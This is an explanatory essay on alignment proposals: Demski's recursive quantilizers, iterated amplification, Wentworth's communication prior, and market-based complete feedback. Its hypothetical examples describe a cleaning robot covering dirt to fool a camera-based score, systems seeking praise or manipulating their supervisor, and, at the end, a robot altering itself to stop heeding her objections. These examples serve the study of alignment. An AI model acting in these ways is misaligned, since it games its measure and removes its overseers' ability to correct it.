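*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which followed within a few weeks, replaces the packages with question-answering systems. People can ask such a system how to clean a floor, and they can also ask it for a value function to judge other question-answering systems or a safe distribution to choose them from. Demski left q aside and said he had no better idea of how to set it.

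The model's structure comes from iterated amplification, a training method proposed by Paul Christiano. In the ideal version, a person answering a hard question can put smaller questions to assistants, each a copy of that person with assistants of their own, and so on without end. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". An endless tree of people is impossible, so iterated amplification approaches it in steps. A person answers questions with the help of an AI model (amplification), engineers train a faster model to give the same answers (distillation), and the person then uses the faster model to answer harder questions.

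Demski puts a quantilizer where Christiano has a person:

1. People supply a safe distribution over question-answering systems and a value function. A quantilizer uses them to select systems.
2. Engineers train a fast generative model to produce systems like those selected.
3. The process draws two systems from the fast model, asks one for a value function and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizes again.
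4. The second and third steps repeat until another round changes nothing.

The first round takes people's feedback literally, which keeps that feedback in control. Its value function might count only explicit marks and ignore written comments, while the systems that supply the later value functions can learn to interpret those comments.

The model also deals more directly with harmful ancestors. People label example systems as acceptable or bad after looking at their code, and they label individual steps in a system's reasoning. The first value function applies these labels to the first systems, and later systems learn to judge their successors similarly. People can mark down a system that hides dirt, a system that fails to penalise hiding dirt, and a system that fails to penalise that leniency. No system judges itself, because the judge is drawn separately.

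In one sense, iterated amplification already accepts feedback at many levels, since engineers can train the model to answer questions about human values, how to learn those values, and how to answer such questions. Demski thinks its weakness is that it is limited by the person in the middle, who has to be able to break a problem into parts. In a safe HCH, people must also be able to follow every step. A very capable system might think with concepts that nobody else has, and HCH couldn't use them. If people noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, they would also have no systematic way to correct it. Demski's model lets people criticise their own ways of deliberating, and the systems then look for better ones.

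He argued that if human judgement still couldn't approve some alien way of reasoning after many rounds of improvement, then no robustly aligned method could use that reasoning. This conclusion seems too strong. His argument shows at most that no method relying on this kind of approval could use it, and only if the rounds actually improve human judgement.

Demski recognised that keeping a person in the middle may also make the system safer. In his model, the result depends on how much people have taught the systems before amplification begins. With very little teaching, the systems have learned too little to pursue anything coherent. With a moderate amount, they may become capable and harmful. With enough, he expected them to reach good behaviour from almost any starting point. He didn't know how to tell in advance which case applies.

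Rohin Shah thought it would be too hard to give good feedback all at the start. For example, a supervisor might not think to mention the space behind the cupboard until a robot had swept dirt into it. Shah allowed that process-level feedback might be an exception. Demski replied that he had intended people to interact with the systems throughout training, and didn't expect good process-level feedback unless people had watched real systems at work. Interaction throughout training improves the plan, but it brings back the danger that a partly trained system will ignore later corrections.

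### How the risk multiplies

Demski's main objection to his own model comes from the bound that made quantilizers attractive. The systems that one round selects supply the safe distribution for the next, so the risk left by one round becomes the c of the next. After n rounds the bound is

c / qⁿ

| Rounds | Bound with q = 1% | Bound with q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
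| 2 | 0.01 | 0.000004 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.000008 |
| 20 | none | none |

If the starting risk is one in a million and q is 1 per cent, the upper bound on the risk reaches 1 after three rounds and so no longer guarantees anything. Gentler selection only delays this, and the model is supposed to run until it settles, however long that takes.

A bound of 1 after three rounds rules nothing out, so it doesn't show that a catastrophe is certain. But the arithmetic does reflect a real effect. If the value function stayed the same, taking the top 1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of the top 1 per cent would be the same as taking the top one in a million, so three mild steps would amount to one extreme step.

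The value function is supposed to change, and Demski's hope depends on that. Each round might produce better judges, which recognise dangers that the previous round could only hedge against. If the first round added a risk of 0.0001 and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.0002. He thought such an argument would be good to have but couldn't see how to show that the judges improve fast enough.

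A comment under *Recursive Quantilizers II* tries to supply the missing conditions by starting from a system that already works fairly well and choosing only among close variants of it. Each new system would have to be better than the last, perhaps on several measures at once and with half the risk of catastrophe, or the process would stop. The only assumption needed would then be that small changes to a good system are rarely catastrophic, which is much easier to believe than the same claim about random systems.

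The comment also objects that a variant might give almost the same answers as the original but prefer successors with the opposite values. A measure of closeness would therefore have to cover a system's answers, those of the successors it would choose, and those of the successors they would choose in turn. The earlier systems would also estimate the risk, so a single bad estimate could spoil every system after it.

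### Drifting to other values

The selection is random, so now and then it will produce a poor judge, which will then choose poor successors. How much this matters depends on whether later rounds correct the mistake. In a simplified version, every system is either sound or unsound, and each round combines two systems drawn at random. Two unsound systems always produce an unsound one, two sound systems never do, and a mixed pair does so with probability k. If b is the unsound share, it changes in each round by

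(2k − 1) × b × (1 − b)

If one unsound system is always enough to spoil the result, k is 1, and an unsound share of 1 per cent grows to 27 per cent after five rounds and 72 per cent after seven. If it spoils the result only a quarter of the time, k is 1/4, and the 1 per cent roughly halves each round. The unsound share grows when k is above one half and shrinks when it is below. A nearly perfect start therefore isn't enough unless sound systems also correct unsound ones more often than unsound ones corrupt them.

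*Recursive Quantilizers II* gives a reason to expect trouble. If either input is poor enough, the output will be poor, and nothing in the model's structure will correct it, so any correction could come only from what the systems have learned.

Demski also worried about systems that are coherent but wrong. A system that wants the supervisor to approve of the floor will choose successors that want the same, just as reliably as a system that wants the floor clean. There may be many such sets of values, each as stable as the intended one. Suppose one system in a billion fits the feedback closely enough to pass on the intended values, while one in a million would pass on some other stable set. To find the intended kind, q has to be around one in a billion, but c is then a thousand times q. The bound gives no protection even in the first round, unless people begin with a safe distribution that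 already excludes nearly all the systems with other stable values. Finding such a distribution would be most of the work that the model was meant to do.

He didn't consider either problem necessarily fatal, but he had come to suspect, for other reasons as well, that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round rebuilds the idea of good reasoning from what the previous round produced, and nothing guarantees that successive ideas are consistent. A quantilizer also produces one system at a time, though a group of specialists might do better, and it doesn't give beliefs about the world a central place.

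### Feedback as a message

John Wentworth, the reader who had suggested starting from a model of communication, took a different approach to the same goal. His *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) starts with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and she wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages, all of which both players know.

| Alice's message | What Bob infers from the literal meaning | What Bob infers if she chose it to be understood |
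|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, even odds | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, equal odds | Square |

If Alice had the circle, she could have said "round" and Bob would have known for certain. When she says "red" instead, he can rule the circle out. By the same reasoning, the remark about the pipe must refer to the square, even though it is literally true of all three objects.

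Let P₀(X | M) be the probability of object X given only that message M is literally true. Bob then updates repeatedly by the rule

Pₙ₊₁(X | M) ∝ P₀(X | M) × [M is the best message for X under Pₙ]

where the bracket is 1 if no other message would give X a higher probability, and 0 otherwise. In this game one update produces the last column of the table, and further updates change nothing. As in Demski's models, an endless tower (what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks) ends in a fixed point.

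The fixed point doesn't determine which convention to use when two messages are both true of the same two objects. Either convention would work, provided that both players expect it, but the rule leaves Bob with even odds. What Alice should say depends on her model of Bob, and what Bob should infer depends on his model of Alice.

People are also less careful than Alice. Suppose she says "red" one time in five when she has the circle, because she hasn't thought it through. After hearing "red", Bob should then be 83 per cent sure that she has the triangle, not 100. One commenter cited research on this danger that found that assuming speakers are literal can be more robust, because it doesn't rule out things people might actually mean. For use with real people, Wentworth would replace the perfect speaker with a rough model of how people choose their words, and a better model would give better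 guesses.

An AI could treat any instruction this way, and Wentworth extends the idea to the AI's own source code. Suppose the cleaning robot's program scores the floor by how much dirt the camera can see. Taken literally, the program gives the robot a reason to cover the dirt, but a robot that read it as a message could infer that the programmers wanted a clean floor and had only a camera to measure it with. Earlier researchers had treated a stated reward function as a message. Wentworth's version would open the whole program to reinterpretation, including its model of the people who wrote it, so a robot might recover even from a bug in its code, as long as the code and the model were close enough to correct at the start.

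He acknowledged that the approach solves almost none of the central problems of alignment, because designers still need a fairly good model of people and a way to point at what people value. The robot's ability to reinterpret everything is a strength, but it also leaves the robot with no fixed assumption to fall back on when an early reinterpretation goes wrong.

Demski objected to building in one particular theory of communication. He would prefer to first specify what learning at every level means, and then teach the system about communication, wireheading and manipulation.

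Researchers have tried modest versions of the idea in the word game Codenames, where players give one-word clues to groups of words. *Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) gave a player a method for reasoning about why its partner chose a clue when the two come from different cultures and so share less background. The method improved cooperation between simulated players. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, by Bills and colleagues, introduced agents that consider many possible partners, who differ in how they relate words and in how many steps ahead they reason, and work out from play which kind they have. These agents did better in experiments where the meanings of words were uncertain.

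This partly answers Demski, because the agent learns how to interpret its partner, but it still does so by choosing among possibilities the designers supplied. Codenames is also an easy case, since both players want the same thing and the rules determine who has won. If a supervisor has never looked under the rug, the problem is her ignorance of the dirt rather than her choice of words, so a better theory of why she chose those words wouldn't reveal it.

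### A market of judgements

Demski kept working on the problem after he gave up on quantilizers. His series *Pointing at Normativity* continues with posts on meaning and agency, and its last two posts are "Complete Feedback" and "Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence". Both use ideas from logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that works like a betting market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares in claims. A share in "the floor is clean" pays one dollar if the claim is true, so its price serves as the market's probability for that claim. Traders that bet well gain money and, with it, more influence on prices.

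Feedback is complete, in Demski's sense, if the people training a system can give feedback on every part of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning it is partial, because people can reward what the system does but can't give feedback on the hypotheses that predict the rewards. In Demski's market, the supervisor can add any trader. If she finds one that treats "clean" as "whatever she will praise", she can add another that computes its bets and makes the opposite ones, so that the two cancel out. Demski also considered letting her change a trader's wealth directly, or letting traders bet on one another.

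He regards complete feedback as necessary for safety but far from sufficient. The supervisor still has to find the harmful trader before she can cancel it. One commenter added that it's risky to push a system away from what its training keeps pushing it towards. A trader that accurately predicts her praise will keep making money, and a trader that always bets against it will lose the same amount, so she would have to keep funding the second trader.

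The last post loosens the distinction between predictions and evidence. In the usual Bayesian picture, the learner makes predictions and the world supplies evidence, which the learner accepts as certain. In a market, a judge who settles a bet is a trader with unlimited money who pushes the price to one dollar or to zero. Demski imagines weaker judges, who push the price only part of the way or have limited money. Each purchase they make is both evidence about whether earlier prices were right and a prediction that later prices can show to be wrong.

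Suppose the supervisor's marks enter the market as a trader with limited money. She marks the floor clean, and her trader buys shares at 80 cents. Someone then lifts the rug, the price drops to 10 cents, and her trader loses 70 cents on each share. Unless somebody tops up its funds, her next mark will move the price less. The market has learned to give her marks less weight without a separate rule for discounting them, which is close to what Demski wanted from reinterpretable feedback. But it learned this only because somebody lifted the rug and had more weight in the market than she did, and her trader loses nothing if nobody ever lifts it.

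Somebody therefore has to decide which traders should start with a lot of money. A commenter objected that proofs can settle bets in mathematics, but elsewhere this kind of market can rely only on the intuitions people began with, so people with different intuitions may never agree. The reviewers of *Learning Normativity* had a similar worry about systems that examine themselves.

Demski reports no implementation of either quantilizer model, and the market proposal is less complete than either. He expects that a modified form of logical induction would give the market mathematical guarantees about learning from complete feedback, but he leaves the question open.

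Demski also left open the question of which feedback a system should trust. The robot should regard praise it would get by manipulating the supervisor as illegitimate, so that it gains nothing by manipulating her. But a robot that wants to avoid illegitimate feedback also has a reason to change itself so that it will ignore such feedback in future. If it then wrongly concludes that her objections are illegitimate, she can no longer correct that conclusion. Demski asked whether one design could remove both the incentive to manipulate her and the incentive to stop listening, but did not have an answer.
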